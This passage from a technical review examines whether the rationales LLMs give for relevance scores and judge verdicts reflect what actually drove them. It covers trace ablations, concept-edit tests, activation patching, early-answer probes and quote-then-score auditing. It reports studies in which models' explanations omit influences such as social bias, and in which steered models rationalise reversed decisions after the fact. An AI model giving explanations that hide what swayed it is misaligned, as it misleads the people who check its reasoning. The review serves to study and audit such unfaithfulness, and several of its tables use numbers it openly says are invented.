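| The trace without the names needed to answer the question | 76.1 |
| The trace for a different question | 70.8 |

The full trace improved recall by 4.5 points over the question alone. But 3.1 of those points came from putting the question where the trace had appeared in the scorer's training. The content of the trace added only 1.4 points, or 1.1 compared with the repeated question.

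Even the neutral sentence worked better than the question in its usual place. Yan and colleagues explain that by the time the network reaches the neutral sentence, it has already processed the question and passages, so its internal state there contains information about both. A score can therefore depend on the presence of text in that position without depending much on the text's content. Lanham and colleagues found no gain from filler, but they had not trained their model to use it. Without training, Re3Rank's scorer also did worse with the full trace (68.0) than with the question in the same place (72.0).

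The content still mattered somewhat. Using a trace written for the wrong question lowered recall by 5.9 points, and removing the names of people, places and works that were needed to answer the question but missing from it lowered recall by 0.6. Adding only those names to the question, about five extra tokens, raised recall to 77.8, higher than with the full trace. Yan and colleagues used the correct answers to identify the names, which a working system could not do, but the result suggests that much of a long trace contributes little. Most of the benefit also came from the early part of the trace, since traces averaged 881 tokens and stopping them at 256 lowered recall by only 0.3 points.

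Deleting all the quoted excerpts from the trace changed recall by less than 0.1 points, although a reader would naturally treat a quotation from a passage as the evidence for its rank. The scorer also reads the passages themselves, so it didn't need the copies. The quoted sentences may still have mattered a great deal when the scorer read them in the passages, with their repetition in the trace adding very little.

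### Changing the passage instead

Another approach changes the input instead of the rationale. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) compare the concepts that affect a model's answer with those cited in its explanations. Unlike a cue test, this method can find influences that were already in the question.

A helper LLM lists the concepts in a question and rewrites the question with one concept changed at a time. The effect of a concept C is the average difference between the model's answers before and after the change:

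Effect(C) = average over the new values c′ of D(P(answer | question with c′) ‖ P(answer | original question))

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different. Matton and colleagues then measure how often the explanations imply that the concept influenced the answer, averaged over the original and rewritten questions. Their faithfulness score is the correlation between the concepts' effects and these rates. It is close to 1 if the explanations mostly cite the concepts that affect the answer most.

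This example applies the method to the rice passage with invented numbers. The passage has a publication date of 1980, and the model labels it relevant with probability 0.20.

| Concept | Change | New probability of "relevant" | Effect | Citation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place of storage | Refrigerator to freezer | 0.90 | 1.15 | 0.90 |
| Food | Rice to pasta | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.60 |
| Storage time | Three to four days, changed to one to two | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
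| Publication date | 1980 to 2025 | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.00 |

The effect of the date, for example, is 0.50 × ln(0.50/0.20) + 0.50 × ln(0.50/0.80) = 0.22. The large effect of the storage place is reasonable, because a passage about freezers is much closer to answering the query. The date shouldn't matter, but it has the second-largest effect and the explanations never cite it.

The correlation between the last two columns is 0.60. It would rise to 0.95 if the explanations cited the date half the time, even though they would still cite the storage time, which has no effect, as often as they do now. Halving every citation rate would leave the correlation unchanged. The table is therefore more informative than the correlation alone. Matton and colleagues likewise argue that users need to know which influences the explanations leave out.

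Four concepts are too few for a reliable correlation, so the study uses a statistical model that pools information across questions. It tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On questions designed to reveal social bias, the explanations hid the influence of both social bias and the models' safety measures. On medical questions, the explanations were misleading about which evidence had influenced the models' answers.

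The method could work for relevance scores, but it depends on the helper LLM, which has to identify the right concepts and change one without altering the others. The LLM would probably identify a publication date but miss the passage's length, which isn't something the passage is about.

### Patching a relevance judgement

Tests on text can show that something in the input affected the score, but not how the network used it. To study this, Liu and colleagues used activation patching, which copies internal activity from one run of a model to another. Most of their experiments used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 web queries. For each query, they compared a clean run with a relevant passage, a corrupted run with an irrelevant one, and a patched run that repeated the corrupted run with one component's activity copied from the clean run.

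In each run, they subtract the logit for "no" from the logit for "yes" to get the difference LD. The indirect effect of the component is

IE = (LD patched − LD corrupted) / (LD clean − LD corrupted)

An IE of 0 means the patch had no effect, and an IE of 1 means it fully restored the clean result. If LD is 3 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and −0.25 in the patched run, IE is 1.75 / 5 = 0.35.

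The effects were largest at the passage's tokens in the early layers, at the instruction in the middle layers, and at the last token from about layer 15. Patching the attention output there gave an indirect effect of 0.35. The pattern looked broadly similar when the model compared two passages, and in two other models of about the same size.

Liu and colleagues then tested whether the model needed these components. Out of 1,024 attention heads, which move information between tokens, they disabled the 80 with the largest effects. The F1 score for judging passages fell from 0.91 to 0.47, about the level of random guessing, whereas disabling 80 random heads made no difference. When the model reranked passages, nDCG@10 fell from 62 to 51, the same as the first search's results before reranking. The chosen heads were clearly necessary, but the experiment doesn't show that they are sufficient.

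In the patching runs, the model answered only "yes" or "no" and wrote no rationale. The results show how a network reaches a direct judgement, but not whether a written rationale would report that process or change it. Researchers could extend the method by having the model write a rationale for each passage, then patching the passage tokens and the rationale tokens separately. If patching the rationale restored most of the "yes" answer, the judgement would depend on information in the rationale. If only the passage tokens mattered, the model would be reaching its judgement without using the rationale.

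### Reading the answer before the reasoning ends

If a model settles on an answer before it reasons, that answer may already be detectable in its internal activity. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) describes a way to check. The researchers record the activity just after the words "Let's think step by step:", before the model has written any reasoning. They average the activity over questions that the model later answers "yes" and subtract the average for questions it answers "no". The difference gives a "yes" direction, and they test whether the activity for a new question points that way.

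Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, used a similar probe on reasoning models' internal activity to predict whether they would call an external tool. The probe predicted the decision with high confidence, in some cases before the first token of reasoning. To test whether this activity influenced the decision, they pushed it in the opposite direction. This reversed the model's behaviour in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and the test, and the written reasoning often justified the new decision instead of resisting it.

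The intervention matters because a probe alone can detect information that the model fails to use. On a bracket-matching task, Ye and colleagues could read the number of open brackets from Gemma's activity with 82% accuracy, but Gemma solved none of the problems.

A probe may also detect what the model is about to write instead of what it has decided. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) separates these two signals. Suppose a model has written "The passage might deserve a" and its next word is "2", but it later rejects that grade and chooses a 1. A probe that finds a 2 at that point has detected the next word, not the final score. The paper also cites mixed results on when answers become readable. In one study, the answers to easy multiple-choice questions were readable early, while in another, precise answers became readable only one or two steps before the end.

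*LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) weighs this kind of evidence and concludes that written reasoning often helps a model but is often an imperfect account of how the model reached its answer. The paper treats this conclusion as a working hypothesis that may not hold for every task.

The decisions in these studies were tool calls and answers to questions, not relevance scores. The nearest equivalent in search is the reranker that gave its label both before and after a rationale, but the second label may just be a copy of the first. Probing the model after it has read the passage but before it has written anything would avoid that problem.

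## Making the score rest on quoted evidence

The model can quote its evidence first and then score from the quotes alone, which is one way to keep its rationale from omitting what swayed the score. In a test on pairs of summaries, a similar method made LLM judges much less sensitive to irrelevant labels, but they declared far more ties. Nobody seems to have tested this approach on relevance scores.

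### Quote, lock, score

The procedure has three steps:

1. The model copies the parts of the passage that bear on the query, without giving a score.
2. A program saves the quotes, so the model can't revise them later.
3. In a new conversation, the model receives the query, the definitions of the grades and the quotes, and gives a score.

The third step matters most, because the model no longer sees the passage. A date on the passage could affect the score only by affecting which sentences the model quoted. The separate scorer that Chen and colleagues trained, by contrast, read the passage along with the rationale. Saha and colleagues describe the opposite order, in which a model decides whether a document is relevant and then picks out excerpts.

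However, the scorer can't recover anything the first step missed, and in Saha and colleagues' tests, models missed 16% to 40% of the text that people had highlighted. Quotes also can't show that something is absent. The rice passage deserves a 1 because it doesn't mention freezing, but a quote about refrigerators doesn't establish that. The score rests on the assumption that the model would have quoted any advice about freezing, and a reader can check this only by reading the whole passage.

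Asking for evidence doesn't seem to make scores less accurate, at least when the model can still see the full text. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that grades essays and other texts against a fixed checklist, cites evidence for its decisions and checks the citations mechanically. Removing the evidence step lowered agreement with human scores on all four datasets, by 0.02 to 0.05 on weighted Cohen's kappa. Three of the four drops were smaller than the standard error, so the main benefit is probably that people can check the evidence.

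### Five judges and three prompts

In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple tested locked evidence on five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each model read a document and two summaries of it, then chose the better summary or a tie. In most of the experiments, one LLM had written both summaries as paraphrases with the same content. Two people compared 100 of the pairs, and one judged 94 to be ties and the other 92, so a tie was usually the right answer.

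The judges saw the summaries under five conditions:

- **No labels.**
- **True labels:** summary 1 had the label of an LLM and summary 2 that of a traditional program. For the paraphrased pairs these labels were true in name only, since an LLM had written both.
- **Flipped labels:** the same labels, swapped.
- **Placebo labels:** badges that looked credible but carried no information.
- **Reveal:** the judge decided with flipped labels, then saw the true ones and decided again.

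There were also three prompts:

- **Direct verdict:** the judge gives a verdict and a short explanation.
- **Criteria-guided:** the judge evaluates accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, then decides.
- **Locked evidence:** the judge first writes notes on each criterion, with quotes and no verdict. It then scores both summaries from 0 to 5 on each criterion using only the notes, and the totals decide the verdict.

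To measure how far labels pulled the verdicts, Tapwal and colleagues compared each condition with the one that had no labels:

Outcome anchoring = F / (F + O + T)

F is the increase in the share of verdicts for the summary that the labels favour, O is the increase for the other summary, and T is the increase in ties. A decrease counts as 0. With the criteria-guided prompt, for example, true labels raised Gemma 2 9B's share for the favoured summary from 9.7% to 68.0% and its share for the other from 6.3% to 10.5%. Ties fell, so T was 0, and the model's outcome anchoring was 0.583 / (0.583 + 0.042) = 0.93.

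### What the labels did

With true labels, outcome anchoring was 1.00 for every model under the direct prompt, 0.91 to 1.00 under the criteria-guided prompt and 0.00 to 0.77 under locked evidence. The measure reflects the direction of a change but not its size. The 0.77 came from Qwen2.5 7B, whose share for the favoured summary rose by only 1 percentage point. The raw counts are therefore more informative. The table shows Mistral 7B's verdicts on 1,000 pairs.

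| Prompt | Verdict | No labels | True labels | Flipped labels | Placebo labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Summary 1 | 550 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Direct | Tie | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Criteria-guided | Summary 1 | 206 | 920 | 898 | 880 |
| Criteria-guided | Tie | 710 | 76 | 71 | 95 |
| Locked evidence | Summary 1 | 93 | 90 | 91 | 97 |
| Locked evidence | Tie | 824 | 825 | 823 | 816 |

Mistral's verdicts stayed almost constant with locked evidence, as did those of the other four models. Under the other two prompts, adding labels changed its verdicts greatly, but it hardly mattered which summary had which label. Under the direct prompt, Mistral chose summary 1 every time, even when the flipped labels gave the LLM label to summary 2. This preference is hard to explain, because Tapwal and colleagues say they randomised the order of the summaries.

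This pattern also makes the anchoring measure misleading. Mistral's direct verdicts were identical with true and flipped labels, yet they score 1.00 with true labels and 0 with flipped ones. The 0 arises because Mistral picked summary 1 whenever it saw any label, not because it resisted misleading labels. At least one reported figure also conflicts with the counts. Qwen's anchoring under the criteria-guided prompt with flipped labels appears as nearly 1.00, although the share of its verdicts for the summary those labels favoured fell from 10.4% to 4.2%.

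Much of the stability of locked evidence comes from ties. A judge that always declared a tie would be unaffected by labels, but it would also be useless. Ties don't fully explain the stability, though, because the criteria-guided judges also tied often without labels, on 71% to 84% of pairs, compared with 82% to 94% under locked evidence. When true labels appeared, the criteria-guided judges' ties fell to between 8% and 22%, while the locked-evidence judges kept declaring ties.

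The study doesn't show whether judges that use locked evidence detect real differences. The five models nearly always preferred LLM summaries to those from traditional programs, but Tapwal and colleagues don't break these results down by prompt. This matters for search because a reranker that gives most passages the same score can't do much to order them.

### Changing the verdict after a reveal

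The judges first decided with flipped labels and then saw the true ones. They changed 76% to 85% of their verdicts under the direct and criteria-guided prompts, and 5% to 22% under locked evidence. Tapwal and colleagues interpret the high rates as anchoring on the labels.

The counts suggest another explanation, that the judges may have taken the second request as a hint that their first answer was wrong. With flipped labels, Mistral's direct verdict favoured summary 1 in all 1,000 pairs, and the true labels also favour summary 1. A judge that followed the labels would have had no reason to change its verdicts, but Mistral changed 76% of them. If the reveal test used the same pairs, all of these changes went against the new labels. Zephyr 7B shows the same pattern, with 82% changed. Asking again without changing the labels would test this explanation, but the paper reports no such control.

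Locked evidence didn't fully prevent the problem either. Gemma changed 22% of its verdicts after the reveal, but only 7.7% of its verdicts with flipped labels had favoured either summary. So at least 14% of the pairs must have gone from a tie to a preference, although the summaries hadn't changed.

### Longer and more confident summaries

Tapwal and colleagues also padded one summary with redundant text or rewrote it in a more confident tone. The table gives the ranges across the five judges.

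| Prompt | Anchoring, padded text | Shift towards padded summary | Anchoring, confident tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.35–0.70 | 4–11 points | 0.35–0.65 |
| Criteria-guided | 0.90–0.97 | 9–14 points | 0.90–0.96 |
| Locked evidence | 0.00–0.18 | 0–2 points | 0.00–0.15 |

The criteria-guided judges were more easily swayed than those that gave a direct verdict, though the gap is much smaller in percentage points than in the anchoring measure. A plausible reason is that a judge that has to consider completeness may reward padding as detail. A relevance rubric that includes coverage could have the same effect.

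The figures for the direct prompt are odd, however. Those judges never declared a tie in the label tests. Without ties, a gain for one summary is always an equal loss for the other, so outcome anchoring can only be 0 or about 1. Values between 0.35 and 0.70 mean that either some judges declared ties here or the figures are averages. The paper gives no counts for these tests.

It is also unclear whether the criteria-guided judges reasoned before they decided. The paper's text describes notes and scores before the verdict, but the printed prompt only names the four criteria and specifies an output with the verdict before the explanation. If the judges followed that format, the experiment compared two verdict-first prompts, one of which listed criteria, and would provide little evidence about chain-of-thought prompting.

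The printed locked-evidence prompt instructs the judge to score from the notes alone, but it also includes the document, both summaries and their labels. The labels were therefore still available to the judge when it scored, and only the instruction kept it from using them. Withholding everything except the quotes would be a stronger safeguard.

The study has no confidence intervals or repeated runs, and it covers only summaries. One of its measures of explanations also looks wrong. When labels appeared but the verdict stayed the same, the explanations reportedly changed by 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale where 0.5 means unrelated and 1 means opposite. Two explanations of the same verdict are very unlikely to differ that much. The counts show clearly enough that verdicts were steady under locked evidence, but the comparison between the other two prompts needs repeating.

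### Real quotes that prove too little

A quote is useful only if it comes from the passage. In *VetScore*, Kartáč, Tovarys and colleagues (2026) had six LLMs answer veterinary questions with excerpts from research articles. The share of excerpts that appeared word for word on the cited lines ranged from 93.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 41.5% for Mistral Small 4. Most of the remaining excerpts differed only in formatting or were faithful paraphrases, but Mistral Small 4 at least partly fabricated more than 14% of its excerpts.

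A program can catch these without any model calls, but its reliability depends on how strictly it matches text. *OpenNovelty* (2026) describes a system that assesses whether research is new and automatically downgrades a finding if its quotes fail a check. The check can accept a stretch of text if 60% of its tokens match. Under a rule like that, "Cooked rice keeps for three to four days in a freezer" could pass as a quote from the refrigerator passage, because only one of its 11 words is different. Relevance can depend on one word, so it is safer to require an exact match, with allowances for spacing and punctuation.

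Even an exact quote may not support the conclusion. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, tested 14 LLMs on 222 clinical questions. Claude Opus 5 attached a real quote to 98.0% of its claims, but an LLM judge found that the quotes fully supported only 37.1% and partially supported nearly all the rest. When the researchers searched the same source sections for better quotes, the fully supported share rose to 85.1%, so nearly half the claims had full support in the source that the model hadn't quoted.

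Quotes that leave out too much would be a serious problem for a score based on quotes alone. If a model quoted only "Cooked rice keeps for three to four days", the quote would be exact but would omit that the passage was about refrigerators. Asking the model to quote whole sentences would help.

### Deleting the evidence

To find out whether a model used the text it quoted, researchers delete that text and see whether the score changes. Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, define two measures for citations in LLM answers, which carry over easily to a score s:

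Drop = log p(s | passage) − log p(s | passage without the quote)

Hold = log p(s | quote alone) − log p(s | passage)

A large drop means the quote was necessary for the score, and a hold near or above 0 means it was sufficient. Suppose a model scores the rice passage 1 with probability 0.60 when it reads the whole passage, 0.15 when the quote is removed, and 0.75 when it reads only the quote. The drop is ln(0.60/0.15) = 1.39 and the hold is ln(0.75/0.60) = 0.22, so the quote was both necessary and sufficient.

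A study of alerts about possible money laundering shows why this check is worth adding. In *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs*, Torres, Cheng and Hu (2026) had LLMs dismiss, monitor or escalate each alert and cite evidence for the decision. They wanted to detect "decorative citations", which look relevant but play no part in the decision. In the removal test, they took out an important piece of cited evidence and ran the model again. The model passed if it stopped citing the missing item and adjusted its reasoning or decision in the expected direction.

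| System | Citations that exist | Sentences their evidence supports | Passed the removal test |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM alone | 62% | 54% | 39% |
| LLM with retrieved evidence | 96% | 83% | 57% |
| The same, with removal and other what-if checks | 98% | 88% | 76% |

In the second system, nearly all the citations were real and most supported what the model wrote, but it still failed the removal test 43% of the time. The third system did better, as expected, because its own checks resemble the test. The test is also fairly lenient, because a model can meet half of it by not citing evidence that has been removed. The alerts came from synthetic data, and Torres and colleagues don't name the LLMs they used.

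A safety classifier did well on a similar check. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) reports that deleting all the text the classifier had quoted as evidence lowered its probability of "unsafe" by 0.44 to 0.81, depending on the data.

But the score may also drop because deletion leaves a shorter and sometimes ungrammatical text. *ICE* (2026) compared deleting text with replacing it, using explanations that highlight the words a model attends to most. For Llama 3.2 on a set of inference problems, these explanations had a win rate of 86.4% with deletion, above the chance level of about 50%, but only 42.6% with replacement.

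The result is also ambiguous if the score doesn't drop after a deletion. *ContextCite* (2024) points out that deleting one source has no effect if another contains the same information, or if the model had already learned the fact in training. Deletion can also change the meaning of the remaining text, for example when "he" in the next sentence comes to refer to someone else.

*CREDENCE* (Rorseth, Kargar and colleagues, 2023) applies a version of the test to search by finding the smallest set of sentences whose removal pushes a document out of the top results. In one example, a false article about microchips in vaccines ranked third for "covid outbreak". Deleting the two sentences that contained both words moved it to 11th. The tool doesn't use a written rationale, but it could test one. If a reranker's rationale had quoted a different sentence from this article, the quote would have been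 a poor explanation of the rank.

Deleting a quote can show that it had no effect on the score, but it can't show that the rationale left out something that did. Luo and colleagues' method removes whatever the rationale doesn't credit, but it can't fix stated reasons that played no part in the answer. It also worked less well on questions designed to reveal social bias than on questions with a planted hint. It cut the number of hidden influences from 12 to 6 for Qwen3.5-27B, but didn't reduce them for the smaller Qwen3.5-9B, because that model's rationales credited different things each time it answered.

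### An audit of one score

Together, these checks form an audit of a single relevance score. The query is again "can I freeze cooked rice", but the passage has two more sentences so that some text remains after a deletion: "Cooked rice keeps for three to four days in a refrigerator. Cool it within an hour of cooking. Reheat it only once." The correct grade is still 1. The results in the table are invented.

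| Step | What the model receives | Result | Model calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quote the evidence | Query and passage | The refrigerator sentence | 1 |
| Verify the quote | Nothing, since a program searches the passage | Exact match | 0 |
| Score from the quote | Query, grades and quote | 1 | 1 |
| Score directly | Query, grades and passage | 2 | 1 |
| Delete the quote | The passage without its first sentence | 0 | 1 |
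| Delete another sentence | The passage without its last sentence | 2 | 1 |
| Add a label and quote again | The passage marked "Editor's choice" | The refrigerator sentence | 1 |
| Add a label and score directly | The passage marked "Editor's choice" | 3 | 1 |

When the model has to quote its evidence first, it selects the text before it writes a score. The quotation doesn't show why the model chose that text, though, and a model that already leans towards a score may pick text to support it.

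Verifying that the quote appears in the document rules out invented or altered quotes, but it doesn't show that the quoted sentence supports the grade. A person or another model has to judge that, and using a model takes one more call.

**Scoring from the quote** gives a score of 1 that can't depend on the other two sentences, except through the choice of quote. The score can still depend on what the model knows about freezing food. It can also depend on the length of the text, since Yu and colleagues found that shortened passages got lower grades. Adding neutral text to restore the original length would test the effect of length, and would take one more model call.

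Deleting the quote tests whether the direct score depends on it. The score fell from 2 to 0, while deleting a different sentence left it at 2, so the quoted refrigerator sentence probably mattered. But the deletion also removed the only mention of rice, leaving "Cool it" and "Reheat it" with nothing to refer to. A fairer test would change "it" to "cooked rice" in the remaining text. Even then, the result wouldn't show whether the model used the storage advice or just matched the words "cooked rice" to the query.

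Adding a label raised the direct score from 2 to 3 but left the quote unchanged. The scoring prompt built from the quote would therefore be identical, so it need not be run again. If the model had chosen a different quote, the label could have affected the score through that choice. As with any cue test, the result applies only to this label, and ruling out chance takes repeated runs.

The quote alone produced a score of 1, while the whole passage produced a 2. The extra point came from something other than the quote, such as the other sentences, the passage's length or the difference between the prompts. The comparison can't settle which score is right, though the definitions of the grades favour the 1 here. It does show that the quote explains the 1 much better than the 2. If a search engine ranked passages by their direct scores but displayed the quotes as reasons, the quotes would explain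 scores that weren't used in the ranking.

The full audit takes seven calls per passage, compared with one for a direct score, so auditing 100 passages would take 700 calls. Quoting and scoring all 100 but running the other five calls on a sample of only ten reduces the total to 250, with 200 calls for the quotes and scores and 50 for the sample.
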